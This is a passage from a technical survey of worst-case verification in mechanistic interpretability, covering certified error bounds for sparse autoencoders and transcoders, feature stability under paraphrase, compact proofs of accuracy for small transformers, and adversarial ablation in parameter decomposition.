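where Z′ is the region that supplies the patch values. One condition is that Z′ contains Z. The other is that the possible activations are closed under concatenation, so that if some components take their values from one input in Z′ and the rest from another, a single input in Z′ could have produced the whole combination.

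These conditions work because a component that joins the circuit computes its own value instead of receiving one from the patch. If that value and the remaining patch values form an allowed patch, the smaller circuit has already passed the test with those values. The larger circuit can't produce an output that the smaller one didn't, so its worst error can't be larger.

The closure condition is very hard to meet in a layered network, because the first layer's activations determine the second's. Combining first-layer activations from one input with different second-layer activations from another gives a state that no single input produces. Taken literally, the condition therefore fails whenever the second layer's activations vary over the region, and the paper reports no check of it for the tested networks. Letting every component outside the circuit vary independently over a wide enough range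 would restore monotonicity, but that is a harsher test, close to pessimal ablation.

Time limits also weaken the claim that nothing more could be removed from the circuit, because the search keeps a component whenever the verifier fails to finish. Both problems affect only that claim, so the proof that the final circuit's error stays within δ still holds.

Hadad and colleagues also checked circuit sizes in another way on 50 individual MNIST images. They looked for groups of up to three neurons whose removal from the full network makes its output disagree with the original. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one neuron from each such group. The size of the smallest set of neurons that does so is therefore a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. None of the circuits they found was smaller than its limit, and some matched it. This is mild evidence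 that the test behaves monotonically in practice, even if the closure condition fails. The check took thousands of verifier calls per image.

### How hard the problem is in general

Better software will make verification faster, but there are limits to what any algorithm is likely to achieve. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how the difficulty of finding circuits in multi-layer perceptrons grows with the size of the network.

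One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on a single input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it. Finding one is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires a search through the inputs.

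The problem remains hard even if the network's depth is limited or the circuit is allowed to be somewhat larger than the smallest. The version with one input can be translated efficiently into Boolean satisfiability, for which good practical solvers exist. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the version with all inputs has no such translation, on the standard assumption that the two complexity classes differ.

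The regions that Hadad and colleagues use lie between these two problems. They contain infinitely many inputs, all close to a few images. Even over such a region, exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so the search has to solve a hard problem for each removal. On CIFAR-10, the search took about 41 seconds per filter.

A more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is much easier. Such a circuit is faithful and contains at least one component known to be essential, but the rest may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues show how to find one quickly for a given input. Their method lists the components and uses binary search to find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. For 34 neurons this takes about six checks instead of 34. When Hadad and colleagues combined it with their verifier, it was the fastest of their methods but left the largest circuits.

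Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why automated circuit discovery gives mixed results. The usual algorithms are fast, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. The circuits they find may work on the tested inputs but fail on others and include unnecessary parts.

They also study another form of worst-case risk, which is whether a network keeps its answer on one input no matter which group of up to k neurons is removed from a chosen set. This is hard too, but trying every group is feasible if the set is small. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets.

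All of these results concern the hardest possible networks. A trained network might have structure that makes its circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. Verification has worked better in practice than the theory suggests. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers routinely handle moderately large image networks, some with millions of parameters.

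Error bounds of this kind remain very hard to prove for transformers, and nobody has proved one for the GPT-2 circuits in the earlier sections. Researchers seeking proofs about language models have instead verified single parts, such as a sparse autoencoder, or built proofs by hand from an understanding of the weights.

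## How large is the worst error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are much easier to verify than a whole transformer, because each has only one hidden layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff bounded the worst errors of these replacement networks in five language models: OpenAI's GPT-2, two of Google's small Gemma models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B. They also tested whether the networks' features stay the same when a sentence is reworded.

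### What the usual score measures

Both kinds of network compute

output = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂,

where h is the input vector. W₁ and b₁ give every feature in the dictionary a score, φ sets most of the scores to zero, and W₂ and b₂ turn the remaining features into the output vector. Ladner and Althoff's sparse autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream rather than an MLP's output, so h is also the vector they should return. Their transcoders replace an MLP, so h is the MLP's input.

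Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders on ordinary text to keep the average squared error small while using few features, and they usually report the average error and the average number of features used as the score. In *DifFRACT*, transcoders matched or slightly beat autoencoders in all six comparisons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one study found that transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two other models, while another found them worse at six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

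A replacement network can fail because its output drifts from the vector it should reproduce, or because its active features change although the meaning of the text does not. Either failure can happen without the other. Ladner and Althoff give the extreme example of a network whose biases keep the same features active on every input, so its features are perfectly stable but its output is useless. If a dictionary contains two features with nearly the same direction, rewording the text may switch which one is active while hardly changing the output, but someone reading the feature labels would see a different explanation.

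### Feature overlap under paraphrase

To test the features, Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia articles and picked a target word in each, preferring words with many dictionary meanings. They read off the features at the target word and changed only the words before it, because these models can't look ahead. The changes had three strengths:

- Minor: replace one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database.
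- Medium: replace every content word before the target with a synonym.
- Major: have a language model rephrase the sentence around the target word.

They compared the 20 strongest features before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If 10 of the 20 features remain, the two sets contain 30 different features, so the index is 10/30, or 0.33. If 18 remain, it is 18/22, or 0.82.

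The table gives the overlap at the layer where it was lowest.

| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
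| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means that about two do. This autoencoder is the least stable network in the table, and GPT-2's transcoder is the most stable. On both Gemma models, however, the autoencoder is more stable than the transcoder, so neither type is more stable in general.

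These figures come from searching a range of activations, not from comparing pairs of actual sentences. Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases of a sentence through the model, recorded the activations at the target word, and took the smallest box that contains them all. They then used projected gradient descent to search the box for a point with low overlap. If two wordings give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which neither wording produces and perhaps no sentence does. GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, so almost all of the box consists of such mixtures. The table may therefore exaggerate how much the features change between real paraphrases, but the lowest overlap within the box could be lower than the table shows, because the search may have missed the worst point.

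### Bounding the output error from both sides

For the other kind of failure, Ladner and Althoff define δ-equivalence. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H.

For a transcoder, the condition is ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ. This norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, so an error above δ in just one of the 768 entries breaks the condition.

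The smallest δ that satisfies the condition is the true worst error over H, which lies between the attack bound and the certified bound. Ladner and Althoff find the certified bound by calling the verifier repeatedly. They halve δ after a success and double it after a failure, then narrow the range between a δ that failed and one that succeeded. The search took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

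At layer 1 of Llama's autoencoder, the median bounds were as follows.

| Paraphrase | Attack bound | Certified bound | Undecided features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
| Medium | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Major | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

The median worst error under minor paraphrases is therefore between 0.055 and 0.225. Under major paraphrases, the certified bound is ten times the attack bound. Llama's autoencoder keeps only the 32 highest-scoring features out of 131,072, and the verifier must determine which features could be among them. The last column counts the features it could neither rule in nor rule out, which under major paraphrases is nearly all 131,072.

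Each proof covers one layer and the box of activations recorded there. A proof for the whole model would have to bound the activations at every layer for a set of input sentences, and these bounds soon become too loose to use. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying one block at a time and checking that its possible outputs fit inside the next block's box. The boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. The existing proofs therefore don't cover a paraphrase whose activations fall outside the box, or the combined error of replacing several layers at once.

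### Does the error grow with depth?

For GPT-2's autoencoder, the median certified bound is below 1 at layer 1 and much higher at later layers. The other four models show the same trend. The attack bounds rise too, so a loose verifier can't be the only reason for the increase. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the later layers are arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak because δ is in the same units as the activations. If the activations at a later layer are ten times as large, an equally good reconstruction has a δ ten times as large. The paraphrases would also lie further apart, making the box bigger. Ladner and Althoff don't report the error relative to the typical size of the activations at each layer.

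Comparisons between transcoders and autoencoders require the same caution, because the two reconstruct different vectors. GPT-2's transcoder generally has a larger δ than its autoencoder, although its features are far more stable. The larger δ does not show that the transcoder is worse.

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measured the effect on the model's predictions instead. They replaced the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction and derived an upper limit on the original model's expected loss. The limit is the sum of the loss with the reconstruction, the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes, and an allowance for new text that needs features missing from a calibration sample.

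In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave tighter limits, because the autoencoders reconstructed those layers better and the rest of the model amplified the errors less. In GPT-2 small, depth made little difference. An average loss can improve with depth while the largest error in a single entry gets worse, so the two studies are compatible. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's result is still a reason against dismissing the later layers based on δ alone. Their test is lenient, though, because to count as informative, a limit only has to be lower than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability.

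### Training for a smaller worst error

Ladner and Althoff also compared two ways of retraining GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to reduce its worst error. Adversarial training uses an attack to find points in the box with large error and adds them to the training data. Verification-aware training computes a set that encloses every output the autoencoder can produce from inputs in the box, and penalizes the size of this set along with the ordinary reconstruction error.

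Verification-aware training reduced the median certified bound by about 90%, to 50.5, and the average number of active features on the original sentences from 74.4 to 13.9. Ladner and Althoff also report that the volume of the error set shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, but in 768 dimensions, reducing the width tenfold in every dimension shrinks the volume by a factor of 10⁷⁶⁸.

The certified bounds have a long tail above the median. The bound was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences and 51,200 for at least one. The search for a δ that the verifier can prove tries 51,200 (100 doubled nine times) as one of its values, so this bound probably reflects the verifier's limits more than the autoencoder's error.

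Retraining also made the bound worse very close to the original input. In another experiment, every entry of the activation could change by the same fixed amount, called the radius. The table gives the median certified bounds.

| Radius | Original autoencoder | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 174.0 | 94.6 |
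| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Both methods nearly tripled the bound at a radius of 0.01 and lowered it only at larger radii. The boxes around real paraphrases are larger still, with a median radius of 0.69, which explains why retraining looks so good on them. A researcher who studies only ordinary text may be better off with the original autoencoder.

A version of verification-aware training that uses less compute, learning only a low-rank correction to the weights, has a similar trade-off. At rank 32, it reached a median bound of 60.6, close to full retraining's, but its squared error on the original sentences was 766, compared with 16.

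Retraining did little to stabilize the features. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stay in the top 20 throughout the box, and about 5,569 features can become active somewhere in it, down from 8,433 before retraining. The true number that stay could be higher, because the proof assumes that every rival feature reaches its highest score at the same time as the feature in question falls to its lowest. The top 20 is also an odd measure for a network with 13.9 active features on average, because at least six of the 20 are typically inactive, and losing one of those from the ranking doesn't change the explanation.

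### Is the autoencoder unstable, or the model?

Ladner and Althoff think the remaining instability comes mostly from the model. The model changed its most likely next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful replacement should change when the model's computation does. Some synonyms may also have changed the meaning. For example, "works" can replace "plant" when it means a factory, but not in a sentence about gardening.

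The top token changed on 21% of paraphrases, but some of these changes may be near-ties that flipped. Ladner and Althoff don't separately report the feature overlap for the 79% where the top token stayed the same, which would show how often the features change without a change in the prediction.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They searched for the single-token replacement in short texts that would most disturb the autoencoder's features. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on four kinds of text, including film reviews and news headlines.

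On Gemma 2 9B, the attack left 20% to 30% of the strongest features in place. Li and colleagues calculate this overlap by dividing the number of shared features by the size of one set, so it corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.11 to 0.18. In a separate test, they switched off individual features in about 90% of attempts. These figures are averages over attacks at each position in the text, so attacking only the most vulnerable position would have a larger effect.

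To check whether the model's representations had changed too, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept such as positive sentiment from the model's activations. After the attacks, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in most cases the increase was under 2 points. The model therefore still represented the broad topic or sentiment of the text while the autoencoder's features changed. This is good evidence that changes in the model don't fully explain the changes in the features. But a probe for one broad concept can keep working while many finer details change, and some of those changes may have been legitimate responses to the replacement token, since a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

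Both explanations could be partly right, since the studies used different tests. A model may keep the topic of a text and still change its next token. Li and colleagues found that their attacks removed more of the original features at deeper layers, which they attribute to changes in the model's own representations rather than to the autoencoders. They do not present their results as a rejection of sparse autoencoders, and they suggest using such attacks to filter out unreliable features.

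### How features respond to ordinary rewording

Unlike these attacks, most rewording is not adversarial. Li and colleagues also had a language model replace one word with a synonym, without searching for a harmful choice. On average, 66% to 73% of the strongest features remained among the strongest, a Jaccard index of roughly 0.49 to 0.58. For the smaller Gemma 2 model, the index is close to the 0.62 that Ladner and Althoff found at the worst layer after searching the box, although the two studies read features at different places in the text. An ordinary synonym seems enough to change a good part of the feature list.

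None of these synonyms switched off any of the strongest features the researchers tracked. An explanation that relies on one very strong feature is therefore much more robust to ordinary rewording than one that relies on the whole list.

For each feature they tested, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model texts that activate the feature, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Most features did well. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

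The failures don't seem to come from badly written texts. Human judges who did not know each text's source rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. But Tian and colleagues had excluded rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which left only 2,061 of 10,000. The 82 failures therefore come from a favourable selection of features. On average, autoencoders with larger dictionaries had less reliable features.

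Average reconstruction can improve while features become less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for GPT-2 that keep the k highest-scoring features, and checked how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the reconstruction error but lowered this rate from 64.5% to 49.7% for rare features. Dictionary size had little effect when k stayed the same. Common features, which are active on at least half of all inputs, stayed active more than 95% of the time.

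The rare features tend to score just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them below it. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest from it only 0.6%. This also helps explain why a feature list can change a lot while the strongest features stay on it.

Huang and colleagues used this finding to design a training penalty that keeps a text's active features ranked above their rivals on a paraphrase. On new texts, it raised the share of rare features that stayed active in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model, where rare features were already stable, and the share fell slightly on Gemma 2 9B. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, instead replaced random tokens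 during training to make the autoencoder rely less on words that usually occur together. They report better performance on unfamiliar kinds of text across several types of autoencoder. Neither method has a proven bound on the worst error.

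## What happens when the unexplained parts take their worst values?

Researchers can test an explanation by filling in the parts it leaves out with random values, or with the values that hurt the model's performance most. The second option, pessimal ablation, is much harsher, but they can use it to prove facts about the model instead of estimating them.

### Random values and worst values

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses random values. The researcher first states which features of the input each part of the model depends on, then works backwards from the output. For each part, they pick a random input that agrees with the original on those features, and use the part's activation from that input. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation can get their activations from any input. If the explanation is right, these swaps leave the model's average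 loss unchanged.

Suppose a model finds the largest of four numbers, and an explanation claims that the model's attention to a number depends on the number's size but not its position. To test this, the experimenter can swap in the attention score that the same number received at another position. The test result is an average over inputs and swaps, so a rare but damaging combination of the two hardly affects it.

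Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, assumed the worst instead. They used an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. Let s(x, a) be 1 if the model answers input x correctly when its unexplained parts take the values a, and 0 otherwise. The proofs rest on the fact that

average over x of [lowest s(x, a) over all allowed a] ≤ the model's true accuracy.

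This holds because the values the unexplained parts actually take on x are among the allowed ones. Only the unexplained parts take their worst values, and accuracy is still averaged over the inputs. A bound of 0.7 therefore guarantees a right answer on at least 70% of inputs, but the model could be wrong on all the others. The bound is on the model's accuracy on the task, not on its distance from the explanation.

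These proofs cover every possible input, but people have to write each one for a particular mechanism. General-purpose verifiers, like the one Hadad and colleagues used, cover only small regions around a few images.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to check them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

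The models solve the task in two steps. At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to into the output. When a number increases by 1, its attention score rises by 1.236 on average. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each number gets about e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times the weight of the number just below it. A number five below the maximum gets about 1/480 of the maximum's weight.

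For the input 51, 51, 51, 52, the average figures give 52 a share of

3.44 / (3.44 + 3) ≈ 53%

of the attention, which leaves 47% for the three copies of 51. Copying raises the logit of the attended number about 21.7 above that of a typical other number, so 52 leads 51 by roughly 1.5 logits. With 10, 20, 51, 52, the lead is about 12.

Some parts of the model play almost no role in this explanation. One is the direct path, by which the last number influences the output without going through the head. It typically contributes about 2.5 to a logit, which is too little to matter when the lead is 12 but may be enough to overturn a lead of 1.5. Another is the effect of position on attention. When Gross and colleagues set it to zero, mean accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

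The explanation isn't perfect. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, although only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and does not use the explanation.

The second proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. On the input 10, 30, 52, 20, for example, a wrong answer can beat 52 only if the numbers in the input together give it enough support. Either 10 or 30 supports a given wrong answer at least as much as the other does, so using that number twice, in place of both, can only help the wrong answer. Leaving position aside, if the model is right on both 10, 10, 52, 20 and 30, 30, 52, 20, it must also be right on 10, 30, 52, 20. The proof therefore needs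 to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Since position should hardly matter, the proof also assumes the worst possible order.

The cubic proof takes 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953. The 4.6 percentage point gap between this bound and the models' actual accuracy comes from inputs that the models get right but that have to be counted as failures in the proof.

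Sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. For example, they use the direct path's most damaging contribution over all possible last numbers instead of a separate value for each one. They also assume the worst about how the head copies numbers far below the maximum, which weakens the bound only slightly because those numbers get so little attention.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proofs in all. The table gives the mean bound over the 151 models for some of them.

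| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without "mean+diff" | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Simplified attention | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Simplified attention, cruder error bound | 2²² | 0.284 |
| Simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Simplified direct path, cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.000003 |

The "simplified" proofs replace a matrix with a simple approximation and then bound the remainder. For attention, the approximation is a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one in the matrix, so the approximation is very good. Even so, the proved accuracy falls from 0.675 to 0.284 when the bound on the remainder uses only the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it can stretch a vector. Making the same change for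 the direct path gives a proof that covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

The better error bound uses the fact that only differences between logits, or between attention scores, matter. Gross and colleagues call this the "max row-diff" trick. Suppose the remainder is a product in which one row of the first matrix is (0.5, −0.2), and the rows of the second are (10, 11) and (20, 21). The entries in each row of the second matrix differ by 1, so the two entries in that row of the product can differ by at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. A bound based on the size of the entries would be much looser, because the entries are as large as 21.

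### How small errors compound

The "mean+diff" trick in the table fixes a more basic problem that arises whenever a proof takes the worst value of each part separately. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where each variable can be 1 or 2. The model is right if the lead is positive.

| | f, x = 1 | f, x = 2 | g, z = 1 | g, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | 11 | −9 | −8 |
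| y = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Going through all eight combinations shows that the lead is never below 1. It is 10 − 9 = 1 at its lowest when y = 1, and 0 + 1 = 1 at its lowest when y = 2. With 64 possible values for each variable, however, there would be 262,144 combinations. Each part alone has only 4,096, so it is much cheaper to bound the lead by

min f + min g = 0 − 9 = −9.

This bound can't show that the model is right, because it combines the worst value of f, which occurs only at y = 2, with the worst value of g, which occurs only at y = 1, and y can't be both.

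In the example, g depends much more on y than on z. Its average over z is −8.5 when y = 1 and 2 when y = 2. The repair moves these averages into f and leaves only the small deviations from them in g:

- The lowest value of f plus the average of g is 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 for y = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2 for y = 2, so the minimum is 1.5.
- The lowest deviation of g from its average is −0.5 for y = 1 and −1 for y = 2, so the minimum is −1.

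The new bound is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This is below the true minimum of 1, but it still proves that the model is right, and it can be computed without considering x, y and z together. In the experiment, this rearrangement raised the proved accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same number of operations. To do this, a researcher has to know which variable matters more to each part, and that information comes from the explanation.

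No such repair worked for the most ambitious simplification. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices, and approximating that product by one pattern leaves only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately to avoid multiplying them. The proof then had to allow for the individual errors combining in the worst possible way, so the error bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error and the bound on accuracy was useless. Gross and colleagues see this as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models, because each additional component adds its own error.

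### Does a loose bound count against the explanation?

The table contains three pairs of proofs, and the proofs in each pair differ only in how they bound an error. When the proved accuracy falls from 0.702 to 0.349, the models and the explanation of how they work stay the same, so the drop must come from the proof method. A loose bound is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is wrong.

Gross and colleagues still propose grading explanations by how tight the bounds are, and their data support this among proofs of the same type. Across the 151 models, the bounds tend to be tighter when one particular pattern describes the attention matrix better. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the quality of this fit accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound.

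The proof has to be short as well as tight, because brute force is exact but explains nothing. Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers one would still have to look up to know the model's behaviour. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ numbers, 64 logits for each of 2²⁴ inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the proof with simplified attention leaves about 2¹².

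A loose bound may not always reveal a gap in understanding. Anyone who knew why the errors cancel could put the reason into the proof, but there may be no such reason to find. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why random errors fail to accumulate, and they point out that even networks with random weights can correct errors. If so, some models have no proof that is both short and tight, however well people understand them.

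The evidence so far comes from very simple models. Gross and colleagues also tested 604 models on inputs of other lengths, but none had an MLP or the rescaling steps of an ordinary transformer. They couldn't find a much shorter proof for the copying step, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

### Later proofs

Compact proofs have since helped with a disagreement between explanations. Two research teams had studied networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as permutations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that the teams proposed mechanisms for the same model that each seemed valid but contradicted each other. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues noticed the conflict in 2024, worked out a more complete explanation and turned it into a compact proof, which gave useful accuracy bounds for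 many of their networks. They couldn't obtain such bounds from the earlier explanations alone. This is a good reason to prefer the new explanation, though, as the previous examples show, it doesn't refute the earlier ones.

Also in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied the approach to an MLP, which the Max-of-4 models lacked. Their model performed modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. They interpreted each neuron as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve, which let them bound the MLP's output without checking every input.

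Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four approaches to interpretability using criteria from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity and the ability to explain many observations at once. They judged compact proofs promising because the method takes many of these criteria into account. Jaburi works on compact proofs and contributed to one in the original paper, so he is not an independent judge.

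### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, has developed this idea, which it calls heuristic estimation. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed estimating a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a specific connection between them.

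Suppose 100 components each add an error of either +0.1 or −0.1 to a logit. A proof that knows nothing more has to allow for a total error of 10. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total has a standard deviation of only

0.1 × √100 = 1,

and it reaches 4 in either direction less than once in 10,000 cases. An explanation with a lead of 5 logits would fail the worst-case test and almost always be right in practice.

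But the estimate is no longer a guarantee. If all 100 errors have a common cause, they can all have the same sign and add up to 10. A dormant component that activates on one input in a million could be such a cause. Wu and Hilton's recombination method for rare outputs makes a similar independence assumption.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to keep the guarantees by borrowing renormalisation, a family of methods from physics for describing a system at a coarser scale. In a magnet, for example, a physicist can replace each block of atoms with one average atom and adjust the strength of the forces between blocks so that the large-scale behaviour stays the same. After many repetitions, some details of the original description have grown, while others have shrunk to almost nothing, so physicists can safely ignore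 them.

A similar result for neural networks would address the compounding problem. If an error of 0.1 could double at each of ten steps, a proof would have to allow for a final error of 102. If researchers could show that the error halves at each step, the limit would be 0.0001. Such a result is harder to get for a language model, which has no obvious scale comparable to distance for atoms. Greenspan and colleagues list candidates, such as the length of text over which information stays relevant, and say that researchers still have to discover the right one. They present a research programme rather than a method, and aim for guarantees "or at least diagnostics" of when one can ignore fine detail.

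### Training against the worst ablation

Researchers can search for damaging ablations while they build an explanation, instead of proving that the finished explanation survives the worst one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mostly by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, uses such a search to explain the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

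The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, here called pieces. Each piece detects one direction in the activations and writes one direction to the output. For every token, a second network predicts how necessary each piece is, as a number g between 0 and 1. The experimenter then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 can be off, fully on or anything in between, and in theory the model's output should stay the same whatever r is. During training, r is sometimes random and sometimes the result of a search for the values that change the output most. The training also rewards a small number of necessary pieces. In the finished decomposition, about 10,000 pieces are in use, and about 205 of them count as necessary for a typical token.

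*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which chose r only at random. Suppose two pieces with g = 0 add +5 and −5 to a logit. Switching both off leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all pieces with g = 0 together detects no problem. With independent random values of r, the average size of the change is 1.67. The adversary switches off only one piece, which changes the logit by 5 and shows that the model depends on both.

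Explanations that pass this stricter test can be combined. Suppose one set of pieces explains the model's output on one prompt, and another set explains its output on a second prompt. If the output on the first prompt stays the same whatever the pieces outside the first set do, then it stays the same when the second set is switched on. The same holds for the second prompt, so the two sets together explain both. This is close to the monotonic property that Hadad and colleagues wanted, in which adding components never breaks a faithful circuit.

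Without the requirement, one could create a separate piece for each training input, with each piece giving the right output on its own input and staying inactive on all others. This lookup table would match the model perfectly on the training data without explaining how it works. The finished decomposition shows no sign of this problem. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

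The decomposition's results also depend less on the test conditions than the transcoders' results do. Transcoders can receive either the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. Those trained on the original activations increased the model's loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested on them, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when tested on activations containing errors. The decomposition increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in every version of the test.

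### How well the decomposition resists attack

Random values of r increase the loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. Adversarial values do far more damage, which grows with longer searches. The mean KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. These are only lower bounds on the worst case, and the divergence was still rising when the search stopped.

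The researchers do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit noise that normally cancels. But such noise explains less of the damage than one might expect. The researchers made the adversary use the same r for a given piece on all 128 texts in the test, to stop it from exploiting noise in a single text. An average error of 40 nats over those texts looks more like a systematic flaw. Testing the same values of r on new texts would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The researchers think that much greater robustness is achievable.

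They also used the decomposition to find circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her", once with an adversary and once with everything outside the set switched off. The table gives the probability of "her" under different tests.

| Circuit | Pieces | Everything else off | Everything else random | Everything else adversarial |
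|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Found with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit has an appealing interpretation in which four pieces carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", yet the adversary can almost eliminate that prediction using only pieces excluded from the circuit as irrelevant. Random ablation isn't enough to prevent this, since a 14-piece circuit found with random values of r failed just as badly.

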